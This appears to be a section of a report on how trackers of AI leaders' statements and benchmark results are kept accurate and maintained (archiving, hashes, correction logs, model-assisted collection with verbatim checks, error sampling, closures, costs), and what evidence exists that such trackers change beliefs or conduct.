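An accurate tracker entry can be misleading a year later if the page it links to has disappeared, the person it quotes has changed their mind, or the maintainer has stopped checking. Most of the remedies take little work if a tracker adopts them at the start, but they are hard to add later because pages that have already disappeared can't be saved.

### One entry from start to finish

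The person, company and quotations in this example are invented. On 4 March 2026, Dana Okafor, head of Northlight AI, says on a podcast, "If we keep building these systems the way we do now, there's a 10% chance we lose control of them. I don't expect us to keep building them that way." A tracker of company leaders' views adds the remark.

| Step | Okafor's entry | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
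| Exact words and context | Both sentences, the interviewer's question and the time in the recording | A clipped quotation that loses the "if" |
| Source link | The podcast's own page, not a news story about it | Repeating a reporter's mistake |
| Archive copy | The page and recording, saved in two places | Losing the evidence if the original goes or changes |
| Date said | 4 March 2026 | Presenting an old view as a new one |
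| Date last checked | 10 March 2026 | Readers assuming that someone checked the entry this week |
| Coding | "Loss of control, 10%, conditional" | Similar remarks ending up in different categories |
| Second check | Another coder applies the same rule without seeing the first label | One person's slip or bias |
| Challenge | In May, her office says she meant the whole industry, not Northlight | Leaving a mistake in place |
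| Replacement | In October, she puts the chance at 3%, and the tracker marks the March entry "superseded" | An outdated view passing as current |

The second coder needs to start from the quotation. Suppose the first coder had chosen "extinction". Losing control of AI might lead to extinction, but Okafor didn't say so, and someone reading her words afresh would probably notice.

When Okafor's office complains, the tracker's staff can check the recording. If she was talking about the whole industry, the entry needs a correction. If she only wishes she had spoken more gently, the quotation should stay with her reply beside it, as with the congressional offices that answered NOTUS.

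Her two estimates may not conflict. In March she estimated a 10% chance if companies kept their current methods. If she thought there was a 30% chance of that, and almost no danger otherwise, her overall estimate was already 3%. In that case, a chart with a line falling from 10% to 3% would show a change of mind that never happened, and readers could find the mistake only by checking her exact wording.

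### Dead links and changed pages

Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024), in *When Online Content Disappears*, a study for the American research institute Pew Research Center, tested nearly a million web pages that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, had collected from 2013 to 2023. In October 2023, a quarter of the pages no longer worked, including 38% of those from 2013 and 22% of those from 2021. If links stopped working at the same rate for a tracker that had collected 500 statements in 2021, it would have lost about 110 of its sources in little more than two years.

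That may be too pessimistic for a tracker that links mostly to well-kept sites. The researchers found that 11% of the links in Wikipedia's references and 5% of the links on news sites were dead. But they counted only pages that had gone, not pages whose text had changed. For a record of statements, a quietly edited page is worse than a dead one, because the link still works and the reader has no warning.

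Social media posts can disappear much faster. Of nearly five million tweets from March and April 2023, 18% were no longer visible by mid-June, and half of those vanished within six days. A script that collects posts once a week will miss some of them. Politicians and company heads probably delete less, since the missing tweets tended to come from new, unverified accounts with few followers. About 6% of the tweets disappeared and later came back, so a tracker shouldn't write "deleted" after one failed check.

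Old Dominion University's *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (2024) reports a much higher loss among 27.3 million addresses that the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, first saved between 1996 and 2021. Only 35.3% still worked in 2023. Among those that no longer worked, the median life was 8.8 years for a site's front page but 1.3 years for deeper pages, such as the interviews and press releases that trackers cite. The 1.3-year median excludes pages that still worked, so the typical deeper page lasts longer.

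A link checker can also miss dead addresses, because many sites redirect visitors instead of showing an error. In the Old Dominion sample, 489 addresses led to the same YouTube video of a Rick Astley song. A checker that tested only whether a page loaded would have counted all 489 as working. It is safer for the checker to search the page for the quotation.

### Archive copies and file hashes

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine uses a crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically. The crawler saves a copy of the page on each visit and records the date and time, so a reader can compare versions from different days.

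The crawler may reach a page too late or not at all. About 6.4 million of the addresses in the Old Dominion sample had only one copy, and the crawler visited 17% of the sample in 2021. A tracker's staff should therefore use the archive's Save Page Now service to request a copy on the day they add an entry. They then need to open the copy and check that it contains the passage, because paywalls, login pages and heavy use of JavaScript can prevent a good capture.

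Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) looked up 5.4 million of Pew's links in the Wayback Machine. About 26% were dead. The archive had copies of most of these, but 10% of all the links were dead and had no copy there. Another 18% still worked but had no copy there, so they could be lost for good.

The same post shows how easily a summary can misstate a study's figures. According to its opening lines, the archive rescued roughly 15% of dead pages, but the figures below them show that rescued pages were 15–16% of all pages, including those still online. The archive had saved 16 of every 26 dead pages, or about 60%, so a tracker that copied the opening lines would understate the archive's success by a factor of four.

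News sites are also making archiving harder. Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, reported that large American newspaper chains were restricting the archive's crawlers because they feared AI companies would take articles from it as training data, though no publisher had confirmed to them that this had happened. heise online's *Fighting AI training* put the total in their sample at 382 news sites, over 50% more than in January. Local papers are often the only outlets that report what a member of Congress said at a town-hall meeting, so this affects trackers of politicians more than trackers of benchmark scores. Trackers can still keep private copies of articles, but copyright may prevent them from publishing those copies.

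An archive can itself be unreliable. Wikipedia's English edition had almost 700,000 links to archive.today, which is unconnected to the Internet Archive. In February 2026, editors found that the service's operator had altered some saved pages, replacing one of his own aliases with the name of a blogger he was in dispute with. *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026) describes how the editors decided to remove the links, even though some sources had no other copy. If those sources had also been saved in a second archive, the editors could have linked to that copy instead.

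A file hash lets anyone check whether a saved copy has changed. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one. The hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

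When the tracker saves a page, it calculates the hash and publishes the hash with the entry. Years later, a reader can run the same function on the saved file and compare the results. The hash should come from the saved file, since a new advertisement would change the hash of the live page. A matching hash doesn't prove that the file was a faithful copy of the page. Someone who controls both the file and the published hash can also replace both, so the tracker should store its list of hashes somewhere it can't quietly edit, such as a public repository that other people have copied.

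### Versions and corrections

Many trackers keep their data in Git, a program that records changes to files. Git stores each version with its date, its author and a hash, an identifier computed from that version and the hash of the one before it. Changing an old version changes the hash of every later one, which anyone with an earlier copy would notice.

Epoch AI links each of its benchmark runs to the exact version of the code that produced it, so its staff can trace a strange score to a particular change in the code. Readers can save their own copies of the data, which Epoch AI's *AI Benchmarking Hub* (2024) offers as a spreadsheet file under a licence that lets anyone redistribute it with credit. The suggested citation includes the date of access, which is of limited use unless the reader or Epoch AI has kept the file from that day.

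A correction log is a public, dated list of what a tracker changed and why. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, needed one in February 2025. Its Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models that anyone can download, had been rejecting correct answers to a mathematics test because of their formatting. Tairc's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that the company rescored 3,751 submissions. The average score on that test rose by 4.66 percentage points, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. Without an explanation, a developer whose model had dropped 200 places might have thought the model was faulty. The bug in Epoch's GPT-5 runs and METR's March 2026 fix also needed correction log entries.

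The log should mark an entry "corrected" if it was wrong when the tracker published it, and "superseded" if it was right then but something newer has replaced it. If the tracker overwrote Okafor's 10% with 3%, anyone who had quoted the 10% in April would seem to have made it up.

The old version also has to be easy to find. When Hugging Face replaced the first edition of its leaderboard, it kept the results and explained where they were in a blog post and in the documentation. One user still couldn't find the old table, and complained in a discussion on the site, *Archive of the last leaderboard*, that he was "heavily reliant" on it. Another participant pointed out that everything had previously been on one page, so people assumed that anything missing from it was gone. A link at the top of the new table would have helped more than the blog post.

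### Automated collection and invented quotations

Scheduled scripts can do much of the routine work. The program behind Rinehart's AI Policy Hub finds new bills and updates a table of what has changed since the previous week. The table helps checkers as well as readers, because a person can review 20 changes far more easily than a whole database. Bills are easier to track this way than statements, because each bill has an official number and text. Finding a statement in a long interview takes judgement, and many people now give that job to a language model.

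Models with web search can get quotations wrong even when they have access to the source. In research published in February 2025, the BBC gave four AI assistants access to its website and asked them 100 questions about the news. Its journalists found that 13% of the quotations the assistants took from BBC articles differed from the original or did not appear in the article. A month later, Columbia University's Tow Center published a test of eight AI search tools, which had to identify the article an excerpt came from and got more than 60% of the queries wrong. Both tests used models that are now far out of date, so these rates shouldn't be applied to the models of late 2026.

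A tracker can avoid most of this risk by never asking a model to supply a quotation from memory or from a search summary. A safer process has four steps:

1. A script downloads new pages from a fixed list of sites and saves a copy of each.
2. A language model reads each saved copy and picks out passages in which a listed person discusses the subject.
3. Ordinary software searches the saved copy for each quotation, word for word, and rejects any that it can't find.
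4. A person reads the text around each remaining quotation, confirms who said it and decides whether to publish it.

The third step takes almost no effort and catches quotations that the model invented or reworded. It should ignore differences in spacing and quotation mark style, or it will reject good entries. It can't catch a real sentence attributed to the wrong speaker, such as an interviewer's question attributed to the guest, or a quotation that leaves out the qualification that followed it, so a person has to check for those errors in the fourth step. If the saved page is an automatic transcript, that person should also listen to the recording, because the software has confirmed only that the words are in the transcript.

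None of these steps finds statements that the model missed. To measure how many there are, someone has to read a sample of the saved pages without the model's help and count the omissions.

Automated trackers can fail without anyone noticing. If a parliament redesigns its website, a script may find no new speeches and report no error. A tracker should therefore show the date of the last successful run, and its software should send a warning when a busy source suddenly produces nothing. Automatic labels can also go out of date. Nine months after Zach Stein-Perlman's newsletter published its last issue, Reletter's *AI Lab Watch*, a page in a directory of newsletters, listed it as "Active" and publishing weekly.

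### Estimating the errors that remain

No tracker can recheck everything, but a random sample can put a limit on how many entries are wrong. Suppose a fraction p of the entries contain an error. The chance that a random sample of n entries contains none is:

chance of a clean sample = (1 − p)^n

With 300 entries and an error rate of 1%, that is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A tracker with an error rate of 1% or more would therefore produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. To find the exact limit, set the chance to 5% and solve for p:

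p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

If someone checks 300 randomly chosen entries and finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. When no errors are found, dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same bound, so a clean sample of 60 gives about 5%. If they found three errors in the 300 entries, the best estimate would be 1% and the upper bound about 2.6%.

An error rate of 1% would still mean 50 wrong entries in a tracker with 5,000, and each could misrepresent a real person. The 1% bound also applies only to the tracker as a whole. If just 30 of the 300 checked entries came from social media, finding no errors would show only that the error rate for social media posts was probably below about 10%. Maintainers who suspect that one type of entry has more errors should sample that type separately.

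The calculation also assumes that the checker notices every error. If checkers catch only 80% of them, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.25%. Maintainers can measure the catch rate by planting errors in a copy of the data and counting how many the checkers report. The sample also has to be random. Checking the most-read entries is useful, but readers have already examined those, so they may contain fewer errors than the rest.

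### Why trackers close

Errors like these are hard for outsiders to spot, unlike a tracker that has stopped. These six projects closed or stopped in 2025 or 2026.

| Tracker | Run by | What happened | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch | One person, unfunded | Unmaintained since September 2025 | None in the notice |
| jhave's weekly AI links | One person | Stopped in July 2025 after two years | Exhaustion |
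| Papers with Code | Meta | Closed in July 2025 | None; closed without notice |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | Hugging Face | Retired in 2025 | Its tests were becoming obsolete |
| Ai2 Leaderboard | Allen Institute for AI | Set to stop taking entries in May 2025 | None in the notice |
| PARAT | Emerging Technology Observatory, Georgetown University | Offline from 11 May 2026 | Staff needed for other tools |

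None of the owners said they were closing because the data had proved unreliable. Other projects in this report also stopped being updated, including the EFF's measurement project and the EA Forum's collection of statements on governance. Trackers therefore seem to fail most often because they are abandoned, though this is a list of known closures rather than a random sample, and people are much less likely to notice wrong entries than a dead website.

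In May 2024 Stein-Perlman wrote in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' commitments* that he intended to keep the page up to date. Sixteen months later, he put a notice on the site's front page saying that he was no longer maintaining the site and might return to it or hand it to someone else. The notice is good practice, because the scores below it would otherwise look current. The AI Safety Index now covers much of the same material, but less promptly than Stein-Perlman, who often published comments on a company's new policy soon after it appeared.

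Papers with Code was far larger and belonged to one of the world's richest companies, but it still went offline. Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026) reports that visitors got error messages on 24 and 25 July 2025 and that questions on GitHub, where programmers share code, went unanswered. Within days the address led to a list of trending papers on Hugging Face, and 9,327 leaderboards had disappeared from the live site. Codesota runs a rival service, so it has an interest in exaggerating the loss, but its *Papers with Code · API* (2026) also gives the location of the last public copy of the data, on GitHub. In 2026 Niels, who works at Hugging Face, launched a revival that uses AI agents to read papers and build new leaderboards. He was checking the results himself at launch.

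The Open LLM Leaderboard left behind more records. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* holds thousands of datasets from the first edition, including the results. The company did not build a direct successor. On its *OpenEvals* page, it encourages people to make their own leaderboards, and its staff recommended several existing ones. Specialised leaderboards may well test today's models better, but they don't provide one table comparing thousands of downloadable models on the same tests.

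PARAT, which tracked AI publications, patents and hiring at hundreds of companies, had the most orderly shutdown. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Saying goodbye to ORCA and PARAT* gave the closing date in advance, explained the decision and listed what would remain. The data, last updated in October 2025, stayed available on Zenodo, a public research repository, and the code on GitHub. Staff offered to help people who wanted to continue their work with the data.

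### What upkeep costs

The main resource a statement tracker needs is usually people's time. If a tracker adds 20 statements a week and each takes 15 minutes to find, save, code and check, that is five hours a week, or 260 hours a year, not counting time spent rechecking old entries. The work also tends to increase as the subject grows. jhave wrote in *Goodbye old format, Hello new site!* (2025) that after two years of thorough weekly posts "I was exhausted, and the amount of work was increasing".

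One person can start a tracker quickly and cheaply, but a new job or an illness can end it. Volunteers can share the work if there are enough of them. According to the Internet Archive, Wikipedia's editors and their software have repaired more than 30 million broken links on hundreds of wikis. Over 200 editors took part in the decision about archive.today. No AI tracker described here has close to that many volunteers, and a group of three or four may depend on its most active member almost as much as a solo project depends on its creator.

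Institutions can pay staff, and their trackers have generally lasted longer. Epoch AI's database dates from 2021, and Papers with Code ran for about seven years, part of that time under Meta. But an institution can decide that something else matters more, as Meta and the Emerging Technology Observatory did. This is more likely when a grant or budget covers building a tracker but not maintaining it. Funders could ask at the start who will pay to maintain the tracker in its third year.

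Automation makes collection cheaper, but someone still has to maintain the software and check its output. Rerunning Zephaniah Roe's survey of Congress every week, at his estimate of $300 a time, would cost about $15,600 a year. Searching only for new statements would be much cheaper. Both jhave and Rinehart turned to automation to keep up, but their automated sites are too new to show whether this helps trackers last longer.

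The safest arrangement is probably for an institution to pay a maintainer, collect the data with scripts and keep a public copy that doesn't depend on its own website. A solo maintainer can provide such a copy for almost nothing by putting a dated version in a public repository every month, under a licence that lets others continue the work. The data from the Papers with Code leaderboards survives only because a copy was already public when Meta closed the site.

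## Who uses trackers and what effect they have

A tracker can matter because people read it, reuse its data, or change their beliefs or actions in response to it. There is good evidence that people read trackers and reuse their data, but much less that trackers change what people believe or do.

### Readers

Epoch AI (2026) reported 987,000 active users of its website in 2025, 4.3 times as many as in 2024. The front page of its benchmarking hub was the most visited page, and the number of other sites linking to Epoch quadrupled to 6,700. These self-reported figures cover Epoch's articles as well as its databases. Web statistics usually count browsers rather than people, so someone who visits on a phone and a laptop may count twice.

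Traffic figures don't show who the readers are. According to the notes for *The most important graph in AI right now*, a podcast interview with METR's head, Beth Barnes, Silicon Valley was "abuzz" with METR's numbers while policymakers remained largely unaware of what was coming. In 2025, Epoch's staff briefed members of Congress, Capitol Hill staffers and the British government's AI directorate in person. Officials who attend a briefing may never open Epoch's database, so web traffic can understate a tracker's reach in government.

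Epoch also asked its audience how they had used its work, and published ten of the replies. The most useful ones name a specific use:

- Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate how fast AI software had been improving, for a forecasting model.
- Rohin Shah said that Google DeepMind was using the method behind the index to understand its internal models, which supported "a wide variety of decision-making".
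- Philip Fox of the KIRA Center relied on Epoch's database of computing clusters for a report on Germany, which then informed conversations with senior German policymakers.

These replies come from a favourable sample. A banner on Epoch AI's website asked for stories about how its research had "informed decisions", so people who had found it useless had little reason to answer. Google DeepMind had also paid Epoch for research. The replies are good evidence that such uses exist, but not of how common they are.

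### What happens to a number when someone reuses it

Citations show who uses trackers and are easier to check than testimonials. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks by an international group of experts, cites Epoch's datasets on data centres and AI companies, and a METR pilot study on forecasting the effects of faster AI research. Epoch lists a Federal Reserve note on competition in AI and the International Energy Agency's report on AI and energy among its notable mentions. The New York Times and The Atlantic have featured METR's time-horizon chart, according to *Measuring is not enough anymore*, a LessWrong post by someone who wrote one of METR's tasks.

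People who find a tracker worth citing may still copy it inaccurately. Globaia's *Faster Than Oversight*, a long interactive page about AI risk, opens with eight large numbers, including a METR figure of "~17 h". The page describes this as how long AI agents "now complete a skilled human's task without help". The figure is a 50% time horizon, probably for Claude Mythos Preview, the last model on METR's chart. The chart further down Globaia's page keeps much more of the original information.

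| Detail from METR | Opening number | Chart and caption |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success rate | Missing | Included |
| Error range | Missing | Shaded 95% bands, without figures |
| Warning about values above 16 hours | Missing | Included |
| Date | "Now" | April 2026 |
| Meaning of the hours | Unclear | Correct in one sentence, wrong in another |

The wrong sentence repeats the common misreading that the chart measures how long AI agents can work autonomously. METR's Joel Becker corrected this misreading in a talk summarised by AI Engineer, which runs conferences for software developers.

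The date in the caption is also questionable. The caption labels the data "as of 7 Apr 2026" but repeats a warning that METR added on 8 May, so the date may be when the newest model was released rather than when someone copied the data.

Another chart on the page shows how copied data can become outdated. The chart, credited to Epoch's hub, shows a FrontierMath record of about 25%, without a date. The page also discusses a change Artificial Analysis made to its index in September 2026. By then, a model had scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. Globaia handled the index change well, warning readers not to compare scores across versions.

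Investors have reused METR's chart too. In January 2026, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia extended its seven-month doubling time and predicted that by 2028 agents would "work reliably" on tasks that take experts a full day. The passage that *Measuring is not enough anymore* quotes gives no success rate, and few people would call 50% reliable. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025, which at that doubling time would reach eight hours by the end of March 2026 and 24 hours by early 2027. Either Sequoia used a higher success rate or it started from an older model, but the quoted passage doesn't show which.

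Academic citations can preserve dates better. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a page called "METR Time Horizon Doubles Every 4 Months" and gives the month it was published and the dates it was last changed and accessed. But the page belongs to the AI 2027 Tracker, a separate site that follows the scenario's predictions, so a reader who wants METR's error ranges has to look elsewhere.

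Critics have made the most careful reuse of trackers' data. Nguyen and Fithian reproduced METR's chart from its public data before testing other curves, and *How to game the METR plot* used METR's published task details to show how few tasks lay in the range that mattered. Nguyen and Fithian also cite Steinhardt, who compared METR's chart to the Keeling Curve, the long record of atmospheric carbon dioxide. He suggested that the chart could guide strategy on AI risk as the Keeling Curve did on climate, though that would require the chart to change people's minds.

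### Experiments on beliefs

No published experiment appears to have shown people an AI tracker and then measured their beliefs. The closest experiments showed people headlines, forecasts, political statements or demonstrations.

Expert warnings can shift beliefs a little. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short opening texts, that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale the effect was weaker and was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the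 number of tests.

The experiments also tested the common objection that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. In one study, headlines about catastrophic risks lowered the perceived severity of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten, which fell just short of statistical significance after adjustment. The next, larger study did not repeat the result. People remained more worried about immediate harms throughout. A page of lab leaders' warnings might have a similarly small effect, but the experiments can't show whether it would last beyond the survey.

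Forecast dates have had less effect. In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some of 2,440 American adults that experts expected AI to threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a control group saw no date. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the three dated groups taken together became more concerned about unemployment caused by technology, but their support for a universal basic income, retraining or limits on automation didn't change. Earlier dates generally caused no more concern than later ones. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss by itself, perhaps because people found it more believable. These results suggest that a tracker of near-term forecasts may not make the public demand action.

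Political arguments had a clearer effect on policy views. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. A pessimistic statement by a fictional politician raised support for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The optimistic statement and a balanced one also made people about three points less willing to sign a petition. Almost 43% of all respondents said they intended to sign one on Change.org, but only about 3% did. Tracker makers should therefore be wary of surveys in which readers say a tracker will change what they do.

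Information about what AI can do might affect people differently than arguments do. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and co-authors (2025), who showed workers videos of language models performing the main task of their own occupation. The videos changed support for restrictions such as a tax on automation, but not support for ordinary redistribution. A benchmark chart is much less personal, so it would probably have a smaller effect.

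Accurate information can also reassure people. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific findings on how automation was likely to affect jobs, and the participants became less concerned. The findings also shifted which policies they wanted, in opposite directions depending on what they had believed beforehand.

People who already know the subject seem harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) tested short readings on people with training or work experience in machine learning and found no significant change in their beliefs. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a longer effort by 22 forecasters and specialists to find near-term questions whose answers would change their minds. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and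 the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved substantially towards the other's view. The study had no control group, but hours of argument with well-informed opponents should be at least as persuasive as a web page.

Evidence on politicians is especially thin. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found no significant effect from a prompt about AI's long-term consequences. A registered trial called *Anticipating AI* may add evidence on behaviour, since it concerns how beliefs about technological progress affect people's decisions about learning. It was scheduled to end on 30 September 2026, and the researchers kept the design secret so that participants wouldn't learn it.

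### A warning to state legislators

The closest controlled test of whether public scrutiny changes conduct comes from fact-checking. In *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, Nyhan and Reifler (2014) randomly divided 1,169 legislators in nine US states into three groups before the November 2012 election. They sent one group three letters saying that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact was active in the state and describing the damage a bad rating could do. Each letter included two examples of PolitiFact's worst rating, "pants on fire". A second group got letters saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements, and a third got no letters.

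Nyhan and Reifler then counted legislators who received a PolitiFact rating of "half true" or worse, or had their accuracy questioned in the media. They found five in the warned group (1.3%) and 22 in the other two groups combined (2.8%). The letters that mentioned only a study made no significant difference, so the threat of fact-checking seems to have mattered more than knowing that someone was watching.

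That is a fall of more than half, but it amounts to only about six legislators. At the other groups' rate, about 11 of the roughly 390 legislators in the warned group would have drawn criticism. The p-value was 0.028 in a one-sided test, which checks only for a reduction. A two-sided test would give about 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The result is encouraging, but another experiment of the same size could easily miss the effect.

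It is also uncertain how far the result applies to AI trackers. PolitiFact already operated in all nine states, so the experiment tested the effect of reminding legislators directly about fact-checking, not of creating a fact-checking service. Most trackers never write to the people they cover, though NOTUS did when it asked members of Congress to check their labels. State legislators get little press coverage and often open their own mail. Another critical page would probably matter less to the head of a frontier developer, who has a communications department and is constantly in the news.

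A more basic difference is that fact-checkers can call a statement false, while trackers of AI views mostly record opinions. The easiest way to avoid an embarrassing entry is to say nothing definite. The warned legislators didn't receive less coverage, but they may have made fewer specific claims, as Nyhan and Reifler acknowledge. Redwood Research worried that criticising Dario Amodei's forecast could also discourage specific claims. Ledgers of dated forecasts are the trackers most like fact-checking, but they are also the most likely to make leaders vaguer.

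A tracker's makers also cannot assume that journalists will do the warning for them. Graves, Nyhan and Reifler (2016), in *Why do journalists fact-check?*, found that PolitiFact's state partners had no effect on how much fact-checking other newspapers in the state did in 2012. In a later field experiment, messages to journalists about the high status and values of fact-checking increased the amount of fact-checking. A tracker's makers may similarly need to approach reporters directly.

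### ControlAI's list and its briefings

The link between a public record and political action is more direct in ControlAI's British campaign. Its statement had a 48.5% sign-up rate after meetings, and two House of Lords debates and an amendment to a cybersecurity bill followed. lgonza and a co-author compared the campaign with eight others. ControlAI gained about 94 signatories a year, while Zero Hour, a climate and nature campaign they considered its closest equivalent, gained about 45.

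This is good evidence that the campaign recruited quickly, but it can't show how much the public list contributed. ControlAI both briefed politicians and asked them to sign publicly, and no comparable group received only the briefing or saw only the list. Politicians who accept a meeting are also probably more sympathetic than those who refuse. A list of colleagues' names may well reassure a nervous MP, and ControlAI could test this by including the names in a random half of its invitations.

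The later parliamentary steps are even easier to explain, because Alex Sobel, the MP behind the amendment, already supported ControlAI and drafted it with the group's help. He later introduced a bill that ControlAI had drawn up to ban the development of superintelligence, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The bill goes well beyond the statement's call for binding regulation, but private members' bills very rarely become law. The campaign has clearly helped a willing MP to act, but there is less evidence that it has influenced the government. Over roughly the same period, ministers had at least 530 documented AI-related meetings with the industry and about one with ControlAI.

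### Do companies improve after a bad grade?

Graders rate the same companies repeatedly, so readers can compare grades over time to look for changes in conduct. But a higher grade doesn't by itself show that a company changed a practice, because the company may instead have described an existing practice for the first time or benefited from new criteria.

The average score on Stanford's transparency index rose when the researchers began asking companies for reports. This is fairly good evidence that a rating can get companies to disclose information, but it doesn't show that any company trained or tested its models differently.

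The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index shows little sign of improvement among the top-graded companies. Between the last two editions, Anthropic's overall grade stayed the same and OpenAI's fell. This doesn't prove that the index had no effect, because companies might have behaved worse without it.

A convincing case that a grade changed a company's conduct would need an indicator with unchanged wording, a dated change in the company's practice after the grade came out, and some evidence of the reason. For example, the institute has asked OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use sooner than it does now. If OpenAI did so and said the recommendation was the reason, that would be a change of conduct, whereas describing its present schedule in more detail would only be more disclosure.

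### Effects that builders may not want

METR's stated mission is to assess catastrophic risks and help people make good decisions about AI development. *Measuring is not enough anymore* argues that METR's chart may be doing the opposite, because it is more useful to companies and investors than to the public. Sequoia's partners called agents' performance on long tasks the "one exponential curve to bet on". The post also compares the chart to Moore's law, the forecast of steady progress in computer chips that became a target for the industry.

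The argument is plausible, but the post gives no example of an investment that the chart caused. Investors had many other reasons to put money into AI, including companies' rising revenue. A commenter pointed out that METR published the chart in March 2025, too late to have influenced models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though it could have influenced later ones. The post's author concedes that governments also use such evidence, and is unsure whether the overall effect is harmful.

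### Which features seem to help

Trackers' makers have strong opinions about what makes a tracker useful, but few of their design choices have been compared with an alternative.

| Feature | Best evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable data | Nguyen and Fithian reproduced METR's chart, and the KIRA Center used Epoch's cluster data | Wider reuse and better criticism |
| Traceable sources | A reader can check Globaia's 17 hours against METR's chart | Finding errors, if someone looks |
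| Uncertainty stated beside the number | Globaia's caption kept METR's warning, but its opening number lost it | A reasonable precaution, based on one case |
| Quick updates | Epoch's traffic grew as it published more often | Builders' judgment only |
| Telling people that they are in the record | Nyhan and Reifler's letters | A possible effect on conduct, from one experiment in another field |

The evidence is strongest for downloadable data, because people used it for work that a chart alone would not have allowed. Epoch AI also provides a small program that lets other software fetch its data directly and preserves links between records that the spreadsheet version loses. Fetching the data directly should help users avoid outdated copies like the one on Globaia's page, although Epoch has published no comparison of how people use the data through the program and through the spreadsheet.

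The growth in Epoch's traffic is weak evidence that trackers should update quickly. In 2025 Epoch published 40 issues of its newsletter, ten times as many as the year before, and 2.7 times as many short data articles. It also relaunched its benchmarking hub, and public interest in AI was growing anyway, so nobody can tell how many of the extra visitors came because of the faster updates. Speed matters to someone who needs this week's scores, but a researcher who wants to reproduce a result may prefer a fixed edition.

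Contacting the people in a record is the easiest of these features to test. A tracker of politicians could e-mail a random half of them a link to their entries, then compare the two halves' public statements over the next six months. The people coding the statements shouldn't know who received the e-mail, and they should record both the position and the specificity of each statement, in case the e-mail mainly makes politicians vaguer.
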